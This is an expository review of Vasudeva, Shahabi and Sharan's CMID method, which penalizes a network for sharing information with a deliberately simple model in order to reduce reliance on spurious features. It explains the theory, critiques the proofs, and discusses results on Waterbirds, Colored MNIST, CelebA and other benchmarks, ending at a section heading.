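# Mitigating simplicity bias for out-of-distribution generalization: the work of Vatsal Sharan and colleagues

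## Simplicity bias and the hypothesis that spurious features are simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on simple features and neglect more complex ones that predict the right answer as well or better. Many researchers attribute the success of large networks to this tendency, because such networks could memorize their training data but usually find patterns that carry over to new examples. It becomes a problem when the simple feature is correlated with the right answer only in the training data. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), all at the University of Southern California, proposed a training method to reduce this bias. Their method, Conditional Mutual Information Debiasing (CMID), penalizes a network when its predictions match those of a deliberately simple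 network too closely. They presented a poster on the work in July 2023 at *The Second Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance and Stability*, part of the machine-learning conference ICML. They posted a full preprint (2023) that October and published the final version in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in August 2024.

### Birds and backgrounds

The leading example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird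 on land.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network's weights θ until the average loss over the n training examples is as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an image, y is its label (the correct answer), and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. This objective does not distinguish the bird from the background. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly.

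Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, in this way. It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

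The background here is a spurious feature because its correlation with the label may vanish or reverse in other settings. The bird's shape is an invariant feature, whose relation to the label holds across settings. A decision rule that uses the background is a shortcut. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is accuracy on data from a different distribution than the training data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if one would not expect future data to show it as past data did.

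### Networks that ignore good evidence

Average loss alone does not explain why a network would prefer the background, since the bird's shape predicts the label better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strongly networks can prefer the simpler feature. They defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes along it. In one of their synthetic datasets, each example had 50 coordinates. A single cut along the first coordinate separated the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes lay in five alternating slabs, which take four cuts to separate. Any one coordinate could predict the label perfectly.

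To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them across examples, which broke their link with the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple coordinate, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones together. The same was true in a version with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity to use the complex coordinates.

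Images gave the same result. Each one had a handwritten 0 stacked on a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 stacked on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use. Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. When the data had a simple coordinate that was 95% predictive and complex ones that were perfectly predictive, test accuracy stayed at about 95%.

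Shah and colleagues also linked simplicity bias to real-world failures by hypothesizing that spurious features are simple. But their experiments used constructed datasets, in which they had set the simplicity of each feature themselves. It remained to be checked whether the features that mislead networks on the usual benchmarks are the simple ones.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

If the hypothesis holds, one can train a network to avoid spurious features without first identifying them. Vasudeva and colleagues justify starting from an assumption by citing the No Free Lunch theorem: no single learning rule suits every task, so no method can generalize under every kind of distribution shift.

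Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which each data point has a digit's shape (0 or 1), its color (red or green) and a label. Across the training data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and color 85% of the time. One possible explanation is that shape determines the label, with 25% noise, while color merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Another is that color determines the label, with 15% noise, while shape merely follows it, 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. When the halves are pooled, the two explanations give exactly the same probabilities. For example, under either one, shape and color both match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375.

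A learner trained only on the pooled examples therefore learns the same rule in both cases, and in at least one of them the rule will fail when the correlation shifts. Lin and colleagues prove that every distribution of this kind has a counterpart that gives the same pooled examples but in which a feature that was spurious in the original is invariant.

They also turned the second story into an image dataset, MCOLOR, in which color is the true feature. EIIL, a method that infers hidden subsets of the data from the errors of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% on shifted test data when shape was the true feature and 17.8% when color was. ERM scored 14.5% and 80.1% in the same two cases. CMID came later, so Lin and colleagues did not test it, but a method that discards color because it is simple ought to fail on MCOLOR too.

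Earlier methods used extra information to avoid the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues require training data divided into known environments. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Their method tries to learn a representation of the data for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Sagawa and colleagues require group labels, which identify the combination of bird and background in each training image. Their group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

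Group labels are expensive, and someone must already know the spurious feature to write them. Methods that don't use group labels also rely on assumptions, which are often unstated. Lin and colleagues point out that several of these methods work only if an ordinarily trained first model relies heavily on the spurious feature. They urge researchers to state such assumptions explicitly.

### The assumption and its two versions

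Vasudeva and colleagues explicitly assume that spurious features are simple features that still correlate reasonably well with the label. What counts as simple depends on the task. Benchmark models are those complex enough to bring the training loss close to zero. A simple model has much lower complexity (fewer parameters, fewer layers) and cannot reach a small training loss, and a simple feature is one that a simple model can learn effectively. For colored digits, a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, is simple. Bird photographs need a ResNet-50, so a shallow convolutional network, a small network of a type common in image recognition, counts as simple for that task.

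The status of the hypothesis changed on the way to publication. The workshop abstract describes the training method and does not mention the hypothesis. The October 2023 preprint tests the hypothesis but formally states it as a definition, in which a spurious feature is a simple feature that correlates with the label. Data cannot refute a definition, so this framing did not fit the tests. The 2024 version keeps the wording but calls it an assumption, and adds the hypothesis to the abstract. The preprint and the 2024 version report the same main tests and numbers, and both caution that the claim does not hold for every task.

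### Measuring which feature is simpler

The first test trains a simple model on each of a dataset's two features separately. Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to say whether the digit is below 5. Vasudeva and colleagues trained one linear model to classify the color and another to classify the digit in uncolored images. For Waterbirds, they trained a shallow convolutional network on photographs of backgrounds without birds and, separately, on images of birds without backgrounds. They later ran a similar comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.

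| Dataset | Simple model | Test accuracy on spurious feature | Test accuracy on invariant feature | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | linear | color: 100% | digit: 86.6% | 13.4 |
| Waterbirds | shallow convolutional network | background: 78.4% | bird type: 60.4% | 18.0 |
| CelebA | shallow convolutional network | gender: 88.3% | hair color: 84.3% | 4.0 |

On the first two datasets, the simple model does much better on the spurious feature. The invariant features are learnable but need a bigger network, and the benchmark models reach 96.7% on digits and 96.2% on bird type. Comparing percentages across rows is not very informative, because the linear model recognizes digits more accurately than the shallow network recognizes backgrounds, yet the digit counts as complex and the background as simple. Only the gap between the two features within a task matters, and the authors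 deliberately set no threshold for how wide it must be.

A second test evaluates the simple models on the real task, with both features present. In Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label in 85% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The linear model scored 84.9% in training and 10.7% on the test set, almost exactly what color alone would give. A test score that far below chance is hard to explain unless the model relied on color.

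The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker than the evidence from the digits, though reliance on the background is still the most likely explanation. The shallow network scored 93.3% in training and 54.9% on the evenly split test set, where using the background alone would give 95% and 50%. But guessing would also give about 50% on the test set. The training score is also higher than the first Waterbirds test would suggest. A network that recognizes backgrounds about 80% of the time, as in that test, could classify only about 77% of the training images correctly by background alone. Either the backgrounds in Waterbirds are easier to recognize than the photographs in the first test, or the network memorized part of its training data.

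### Where the hypothesis fails

CelebA does not fit the assumption that spurious features are simple. Vasudeva and colleagues drew equal numbers of images from all four combinations of hair color and gender, so that neither feature predicted the other. The simple model learned both about equally well. The researchers conclude that the two features are of similar complexity, which they say explains why CMID does less well on CelebA than on other datasets.

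Ordinary training nonetheless does poorly there on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, in a training set with only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images. So a spurious feature can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy without being much simpler than the invariant one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) offers a partial explanation by showing that spurious features of similar or slightly lower complexity than the invariant feature can still substantially slow its learning.

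Spurious features can also be harder to learn than the genuine ones, and then they seem to do no harm. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles. They stacked pairs of images and treated the upper one as spurious. In training, both images predicted the label perfectly. The lower image showed a coat or a dress, with an average depth of 3.9. When the upper image was an airplane or a car (depth 6.8), the network still got 98.95% right with the upper image blanked out. When the upper image was a handwritten digit (depth 2.2), accuracy fell to 50.75%. They add that difficulty depends on the model as well as the data. For example, a white patch whose position gives away the label misleads a network that is sensitive to position but does not affect one that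 is insensitive to it.

This supports the claim that the spurious features that cause trouble are mostly the easy ones, which is narrower than what Vasudeva and colleagues assume. The narrower claim may be enough for a debiasing method. It also suggests why the pattern looks so regular on benchmarks. Researchers build robustness benchmarks around cases where ordinary training fails, so they would rarely include a spurious feature that networks ignore.

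How consistently spurious features are simpler than invariant ones is still partly a matter of judgment. Vasudeva and colleagues list seven datasets, including CelebA, where they say the spurious features seem simpler. They measured feature complexity on three of the seven, and two of those fit the pattern. In the four they did not measure, negation words are correlated with the logical relation between two sentences, mentions of demographic groups with the toxicity of online comments, the hospital a tissue image came from with the presence of a tumor, and race and gender with income. It is easy to believe that negation words are the simpler feature, since a model can spot them one at a time. This is much less obvious for hospitals without a measurement, because the cue is a difference in how the images look.

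## How CMID trains a model away from simple features

CMID trains two models in turn. A low-capacity simple model learns the task by ERM, and if the hypothesis holds, it ends up relying on the spurious features. The final model, which is the one meant for use, then minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for sharing information with the simple model:

$$\hat{M} = \arg\min_{M}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(M; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\hat{I}(M; M_s \mid Y)$$

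Here M_s is the trained simple model, Y is the label, and Î is an estimate of the conditional mutual information (CMI) between the two models' predictions. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives ERM. Vasudeva and colleagues compare the scheme to knowledge distillation in reverse, because distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, while CMID trains a large network not to imitate a small one.

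Independent evidence supports using a simple model as a stand-in for what a large network learns first. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers throughout training. Early on, a linear classifier accounted for most of a network's performance, and the network retained what it had learned in that phase as it learned more complex functions.

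### Shared information, given the label

For models that output a class, the CMI is

$$I(M; M_s \mid Y) = \sum_{y} p(y) \sum_{m,\,m'} p(m, m' \mid y)\,\log \frac{p(m, m' \mid y)}{p(m \mid y)\,p(m' \mid y)}$$

where p(m, m′ | y) is the share of examples with label y on which the final model predicts m and the simple model predicts m′. If the two predictions are independent within each class, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the CMI is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

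Suppose the simple model gets 90 of 100 waterbirds right and misses the 10 that stand on land. The table gives the CMI within this class for four possible final models.

| Final model's errors | Both right | Only simple model right | Only final model right | Both wrong | CMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same 10 birds | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.325 |
| 10 birds, independent of the simple model's errors | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
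| 10 other birds | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.011 |
| none | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A final model that uses the background makes the same errors as the simple model and receives the full penalty. The third row shows that a model also receives a small penalty if it avoids the simple model's errors more often than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

Conditioning on the label matters because any two models that predict the label well must agree most of the time. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds were equally common and 95% of them stood on the matching background. A perfect classifier of birds would then have 0.49 nats of mutual information with the background, out of a possible 0.69, even if it didn't use the background at all. Penalizing unconditional mutual information would push this classifier to make mistakes. Its CMI is zero, because its predictions do not vary once the label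 is given. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) minimizes the unconditional mutual information between a network's predictions and an inferred bias, but it counts a network as biased only if that quantity is far above the mutual information between the label and the bias.

The last row of the table shows a problem for CMID. A model that fits every training label has zero CMI with any other model, whatever features it used. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds fitted every training label, yet its worst-group accuracy was poor. The penalty can therefore influence the final model only before that model has fitted the training set, and it has to depend on more than whether each prediction is right or wrong.

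### Making the penalty trainable

The estimator that Vasudeva and colleagues use does respond to something finer, although they introduced it for a different reason. A two-class model outputs a probability M(x), and a threshold at 0.5 turns that into a prediction. The threshold is a step, flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent gets no direction from it. They replace the step with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

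$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-T(M(x) - 0.5)}}, \qquad T = 12.5$$

A probability of 0.6 then counts as 0.78 of a positive prediction, and 0.9 counts as 0.99. The estimator averages these soft values over the examples of a class to get p(m | y), and averages the products of the two models' soft values to get p(m, m′ | y). A larger T brings the estimate closer to the exact CMI but makes the curve more like a step. Tasks with more than two classes use a softmax function, which generalizes the sigmoid.

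Partway through training, a network might give waterbirds on water a probability of 0.9 and waterbirds on land 0.6. If the simple model's outputs differ in the same direction, the estimated CMI is positive and its gradient pushes the network's two outputs together. Once the network gives every waterbird a probability near 1, the soft values are nearly equal and there is little left to penalize. The sigmoid is also about 130 times flatter there than at 0.5. The network can close the gap between the two backgrounds by learning the bird's shape or by memorizing the few waterbirds on land, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two.

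This may be why the penalty needs to grow during training. At epoch t, λ equals λ_c(1 + t/S), where an epoch is one pass through the training data, λ_c is the starting value and S controls the rate of growth. The Waterbirds command in Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan's released code sets λ_c = 20 and S = 4 for 100 epochs, so λ passes 500 by the end. On Colored MNIST, λ rises from 4 to about 23. The researchers tuned λ_c separately for each dataset, with values ranging from 0.5 for tumor images to 3,000 for a version of the slab data, where the simple model is perfect and the CMI is tiny.

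Vasudeva and colleagues checked on Colored MNIST that penalizing the estimate also lowers the exact CMI, computed from thresholded predictions. The exact CMI fell during training with CMID and rose with ERM. A quarter of Colored MNIST's labels are deliberately wrong, which makes them hard to fit completely. The same check would be less informative on Waterbirds, because a network trained by ERM can also reach zero CMI by fitting every label.

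They chose mutual information over simpler penalties, such as making the two models' predictions orthogonal, because it captures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. This advantage mostly disappears in two-class tasks, because two yes-or-no variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. The estimate is therefore zero exactly when the soft predictions are uncorrelated within each class. It is also noisy, since each training step computes it from a single batch of images. A Waterbirds batch has 128 images, and on average only one or two show a waterbird on land.

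### Choosing the simple model

The simple model has to be strong enough to learn the spurious feature but too weak to learn the invariant one. Vasudeva and colleagues tried four candidates on Waterbirds: a linear model, a shallow network with two convolutional layers, and two deep networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The shallow network gave the best results. They explain that the linear model is too weak to recognize backgrounds, while the ResNets learn the birds as well as the backgrounds, so the penalty also discourages the final model from using the birds. Even so, using either ResNet as the simple model gave much better worst-group accuracy than ERM. They kept the final model's settings from the main experiments, which used the shallow network, and this may have favored that network.

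Colored MNIST gave a similar result. The final model there is a network with one hidden layer, and using a linear model as the simple model worked better than using another network with one hidden layer.

For the other datasets, they chose the simple model based on the final model's architecture. The simple model is linear if the final model is a small network, a shallow convolutional network if it is a deep image network, and a small network that reads the same text if it is BERT, a pretrained language model. This rule is convenient because it requires no knowledge of the spurious feature, but it doesn't detect when the simple model has learned the invariant feature.

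They made one exception, in an experiment on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. There they used the same pretrained ResNet-18 as both the simple and the final model, reasoning that it already relied more on the texture of objects than on their shape. ResNet-18 does not meet their own definition of a simple model. So CMID needs a first model that has the unwanted bias, and choosing one with low capacity is one way to get it.

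### The effect on two Gaussian features

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the penalty works as intended in a small mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An invariant feature X₁ is normally distributed with mean yμ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. A spurious feature X₂ has mean aμ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, where a equals y with probability η and −y otherwise. Given y, the two features are independent. The final model is a weighted sum w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, while the simple model may use only one of the features. Both minimize squared error.

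Their illustration has μ₁ = μ₂ = 5, σ₁ = 1.5 and σ₂ = 0.5. They do not state η for it, so take η = 0.99. The best model that uses only X₂ has a mean squared error of 0.049, against 0.083 for X₁, so the simple model picks the spurious feature. ERM with both features gives

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2'}\cdot\frac{\sigma_2'^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{5}{4.9}\cdot\frac{1.24}{2.25} \approx 0.56$$

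where μ₂′ = (2η − 1)μ₂ = 4.9 is the mean of X₂ when y = +1, and σ₂′² = σ₂² + μ₂² − μ₂′² = 1.24 is its variance given the label. The spurious feature gets nearly twice the weight of the invariant one.

The theorem replaces the penalty with a hard limit: the CMI with the simple model may not exceed ½ log(1 + c²). If the ERM solution already meets the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution satisfies

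$$\frac{|w_1|}{|w_2|} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}$$

With c = 0.01, the limit is about 0.00005 nats and the ratio rises to about 33. The change matters most for examples whose spurious feature points to the wrong class, where ERM classifies about 1% correctly and the constrained model classifies 99.9% correctly. The published theorem also covers d invariant features, where the ratio for each is smaller by a factor of √d. Another theorem gives a similar result for two spurious features, under an extra condition on their variances.

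The published proposition contains an error in the condition for the simple model to pick X₂. It requires μ₁σ₂′²/(μ₂′σ₁²) to be below 1, whereas the proof correctly derives the condition with the means squared:

$$\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_2'^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_2'^2}{\sigma_1^2} < 1$$

Only the squared version can be right, because the other one changes if X₁ is measured in centimeters instead of meters, and the unit does not affect how well X₁ predicts the label. The correction makes a negligible difference in the example, raising the threshold for how often the spurious feature must agree with the label from 98.05% to 98.13%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a related condition for a toy model without noise, where the spurious feature dominates if its strength times (2η − 1) exceeds the strength of the invariant feature.

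If η is below the threshold, say 0.95, the simple model in this example would use the invariant feature, and a tight limit on the CMI would then push the final model to use the spurious one.

The proof also treats X₂ as Gaussian with variance σ₂² once the label is known, but it is actually a mixture. When y = +1, 99% of its values lie around 5 and 1% around −5, which raises the variance from 0.25 to 1.24. For a limit this tight, the correct calculation gives a weight ratio of about 74 instead of 33, so the theorem understates the effect here. Its qualitative conclusion still holds.

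The theorem has less to do with simplicity than its role in the paper suggests. In the 2023 preprint, where there is just one invariant feature, Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that the two features are about equally complex and that they made the spurious one easier to learn by giving it less noise relative to its signal. In the example above, the sign of the spurious feature matches the label 99.0% of the time, against 99.96% for X₁. The simple model picks the less accurate spurious feature only because squared error penalizes the wider spread of X₁. So the theorem describes what the penalty does once the simple model has picked the spurious feature, but it gives no reason to expect that choice in real data.

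### A guarantee for unseen environments

The paper's other guarantee does not require Gaussian features, but assumes that the data come from several environments, such as hospitals. CMID does not need to know which example came from which environment. A feature is invariant if, once its value is known, the environment gives no further information about the label, and variant otherwise. Earlier work had shown that the best predictor for generalizing to new environments is the maximal invariant predictor, which is the invariant predictor that carries the most information about the label. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, among models whose CMI with the simple model is exactly zero, the one with the lowest loss is the maximal invariant predictor.

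The proof relies on three assumptions:

- Invariant features are all complex, while variant features include both simple and complex ones, and the simple ones help predict the label.
- Given the label, invariant and variant features are independent.
- Given the label, simple and complex variant features share information, part of which comes from the environment. For example, a hospital's scanner might affect both the overall brightness of an image and its fine texture.

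By the first assumption, the simple model can capture only the simple variant features. The constraint therefore rules out a final model that uses those features. It also rules out one that uses the complex variant features, because they share information with the simple ones. A constant prediction and the invariant features both meet the constraint, and the invariant features have the lower loss. The proof does not cover models that combine several of these candidates.

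The result depends mainly on the assumption that simple models capture no invariant features, a stricter form of the hypothesis about spurious features. Vasudeva and colleagues call this assumption key and concede that it may not always hold in practice. Taken literally, it fails even on Colored MNIST, where a linear model can classify most uncolored digits correctly. But the proof needs only the weaker condition that the simple model does not use the invariant feature after training on the actual task. This is approximately true on Colored MNIST, where the linear model relied almost entirely on color. It is much less likely on CelebA, where the two features are about equally simple. If the simple model does use hair color, the invariant feature in CelebA, the zero-CMI constraint rules out the invariant predictor as well.

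## What CMID achieved on the benchmarks

Vasudeva and colleagues tested CMID on ten benchmark datasets and on synthetic slab data. It beat ERM on all ten. The main rival methods differ in how much someone has to know about the spurious feature in advance:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model by ERM, then trains a second in which the examples the first got wrong count for more. It needs no group labels for training.
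- EIIL looks for a classifier that works in all the subsets it infers from an ERM model's errors. It needs no group labels for training either.
- Group DRO, which minimizes worst-group loss, needs a group label for every training example.
- ReBias trains a network to represent its inputs differently from a set of deliberately biased models. It needs no group labels, but it is aimed mainly at texture and color biases.

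Another method, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains a deliberately biased network to find the examples that the main network should focus on. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that LfF assumes spurious features are easier to learn than task-relevant ones, which is close to CMID's assumption.

The table gives the main results. Higher is better in every row except the biographies.

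| Dataset | Measure | ERM | JTT | CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | accuracy, color reversed | 16.4% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| Color+patch MNIST | accuracy, color and patch reversed | 14.0% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Adult-Confounded | accuracy, group correlation reversed | 31.1% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy at a new hospital | 66.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-9 | shape bias (0–100) | 31.0 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
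| Biographies | correlation with gender norms | 0.66 | not tested | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| CelebA | worst-group accuracy | 47.2% | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| MultiNLI | worst-group accuracy | 67.9% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | 57.4% | 69.3% | 74.8% |

CMID is ahead of JTT on four datasets, about level on two and behind on three.

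### Slab data, where the simple model makes no errors

The slab experiment tests simplicity bias. Vasudeva and colleagues used two versions of Shah and colleagues' data, each with one simple coordinate and one complex coordinate made of three or five slabs. Either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, so accuracy cannot show whether a network uses both. The researchers therefore looked at the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. With a wider margin, small changes to an input are less likely to change the network's answer. Shah and colleagues had found that simplicity bias causes standard training to produce classifiers with small margins.

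JTT can't help here because its first model makes no errors, so there is nothing to reweight. The exact CMI doesn't help either, because it is zero when the simple model is perfect. But CMID's estimate uses probabilities, and the simple model is less confident about examples close to its decision boundary, so the estimate is slightly above zero and can be penalized. Vasudeva and colleagues multiplied it by a starting weight of 150 for three slabs and 3,000 for five. Judging by plots of the decision boundaries, the resulting network used both coordinates and had a wider margin than the ERM network.

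JTT can have a similar problem on real data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, leaves JTT out of its CivilComments comparison because an ERM-trained BERT misclassified only about 3% of examples, too few for the reweighting to converge. Liu and colleagues did get JTT to work on that dataset, so the problem depends on how the first model is trained.

### Tests that reverse the shortcut

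On Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that uses only the digit can score at most 75%. When color agreed with the label in only 10% of test images, CMID scored 68.9%, against 16.4% for ERM and 62.8% for EIIL. On i.i.d. test data, where color agrees with the label 90% of the time, accuracy fell from 88.6% with ERM to 69.2% with CMID. Most of that drop is unavoidable for a network that ignores color, because of the 75% ceiling. The remaining 6 points were lost because the network learned the digits imperfectly. CMID's two scores are almost equal, which suggests that the network hardly used color.

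Group DRO scored only 13.6% on the reversed data, despite having group labels. This is probably because its groups here were the two training environments, and color predicts the label well in both. Labels for each combination of digit class and color would be much more useful. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), group DRO with subgroup annotations reached 73.1% on the worst group of a Colored MNIST benchmark.

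A harder version adds a second spurious feature, a small patch in one of two corners. Its position agrees with the label as often as color does, but the two are otherwise independent. ERM scored 93.7% on i.i.d. data and 14.0% on reversed data. This is close to what a network would score if it followed color and patch when they agreed and used the digit only to break ties:

$$0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.75 = 94.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.75 = 14.5\%$$

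CMID scored 60.3% and 59.4%. A linear model can pick up both cues at once, so a single penalty can cover both. Some methods that use environment labels did much worse with two cues than with one. Predict then Interpolate (PI) scored 70.2% on reversed data when color was the only cue and 15.3% when there was also a patch. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, fell from 66.9% to 13.4%. With two cues, only BLOOD, which also uses environment labels, did better than CMID, scoring 62.3%.

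Adult-Confounded applies the same idea to census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the training data, 94% of people in the two male subgroups (Black and non-Black) earn more than that, compared with 6% in the two female subgroups. The test set reverses these rates. CMID and EIIL both reached 78.8% accuracy on the test set, compared with 31.1% for ERM. EIIL's training accuracy was 9 points lower than its test accuracy, so it may have overcorrected by using sex as a predictor in the opposite direction. CMID's training accuracy was 76.2%, much closer to its test accuracy.

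### Tumor images from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is the most realistic of these tests because its distribution shift comes from real differences between hospitals. The training images come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumor.

CMID averaged 77.9% at the test hospital, against 66.5% for ERM and 78.0% for JTT. In Vasudeva and colleagues' table, CMID has a larger gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy than JTT. CMID scored 94.0% in training, a gap of 16.1 points, while JTT scored 88.4%, a gap of 10.4. They write, however, that JTT's gap is much larger.

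The averages are also very uncertain. Because JTT's accuracy varied so much between runs, the researchers ran both methods with eight random seeds, then picked three of the eight at random and averaged those. Averaging all eight would have been more reliable. CMID's standard deviation was 7.7 points, which with three runs gives a standard error of about 4.4. So although the two methods tied, CMID could be several points better or worse than JTT. The 11-point lead over ERM is more likely to be real, but some of it may come from tuning, because Vasudeva and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for CMID and took the ERM result from an earlier paper that used 0.00001.

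### Tests without a simpler first model

Two of the results provide little evidence about the value of a *simple* model, because the first and final models on ImageNet-9 were both ResNet-18. For the first result, the test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. CMID raised it from 31.0% to 40.2%, and JTT did about as well. The researchers selected the model with the highest shape bias in each run, so the reported values are probably somewhat too high. CMID also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard image networks misclassify, from 32.6% to 35.5%, while JTT lowered it to 30.7%. CMID's gain of 2.9 points is modest evidence of an improvement, because the standard deviation over three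 runs was 2.6 points.

The biographies test uses linear models at both stages. The task is to infer a person's occupation from a short biography. A classifier may favor people whose biographies fit the gender norms of the occupation, even apart from pronouns. The test measures this bias across 25 occupations, as the rank correlation between the share of an occupation's biographies that contain "she" and how closely the classifier's predictions for that occupation track a separate model's predictions of gender. CMID lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.38. Training a separate classifier for each gender lowered it only to 0.60.

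Reported accuracy was 95% with ERM and 96% with CMID, so CMID did not visibly reduce accuracy. But this may not be a sensitive check, because the system uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each occupation. If the reported accuracy is an average over these classifiers, answering "no" every time would also score about 96%.

### Worst-group accuracy and its cost

The four remaining datasets are the standard tests of worst-group accuracy: Waterbirds, CelebA and the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious features are mentions of eight demographic attributes. Each combination of a label and an attribute is a group,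 so CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups.

JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than CMID on three of the four datasets. On CivilComments, CMID's 74.8% was higher than both JTT's result and group DRO's 69.9%, although group DRO had group labels for training. Group DRO was clearly the best method on the other three datasets, with 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

Improving worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy, because a spurious feature helps on most examples. The next table shows how CMID and JTT changed both accuracies relative to ERM, in percentage points.

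| Dataset | CMID: worst group | CMID: average | JTT: worst group | JTT: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +11.7 | −8.7 | +14.1 | −4.0 |
| CelebA | +28.1 | −11.1 | +33.9 | −7.6 |
| MultiNLI | +3.6 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −3.8 |
| CivilComments | +17.4 | −8.4 | +11.9 | −1.5 |

On the two image datasets, JTT did better than CMID on both measures. On the text datasets, each method did better on one measure. On Waterbirds, CMID gained about as much worst-group accuracy as it lost in average accuracy, as Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that users who care more about average accuracy could weaken the penalty or consider average accuracy when selecting a model.

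Their description of CelebA is harder to accept. They call CMID "not very effective" there and say this is because hair color and gender are similarly complex. Yet its 28.1-point gain over ERM is the largest of the four. The result looks weak only next to JTT and LfF, which reached 81.1% and 77.2%. If the simple model could use both features equally easily, the penalty should have discouraged both and helped little.

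The simple model may still have relied on gender. The complexity test used a balanced sample, but in the real training data gender helps to predict hair color. CMID may also have made the network answer "blond" more often. That would raise accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, without making the network better at recognizing hair color, and it would fit the large drop in average accuracy. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but accuracy for each of the four groups would help.

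### Model selection uses information about the shift

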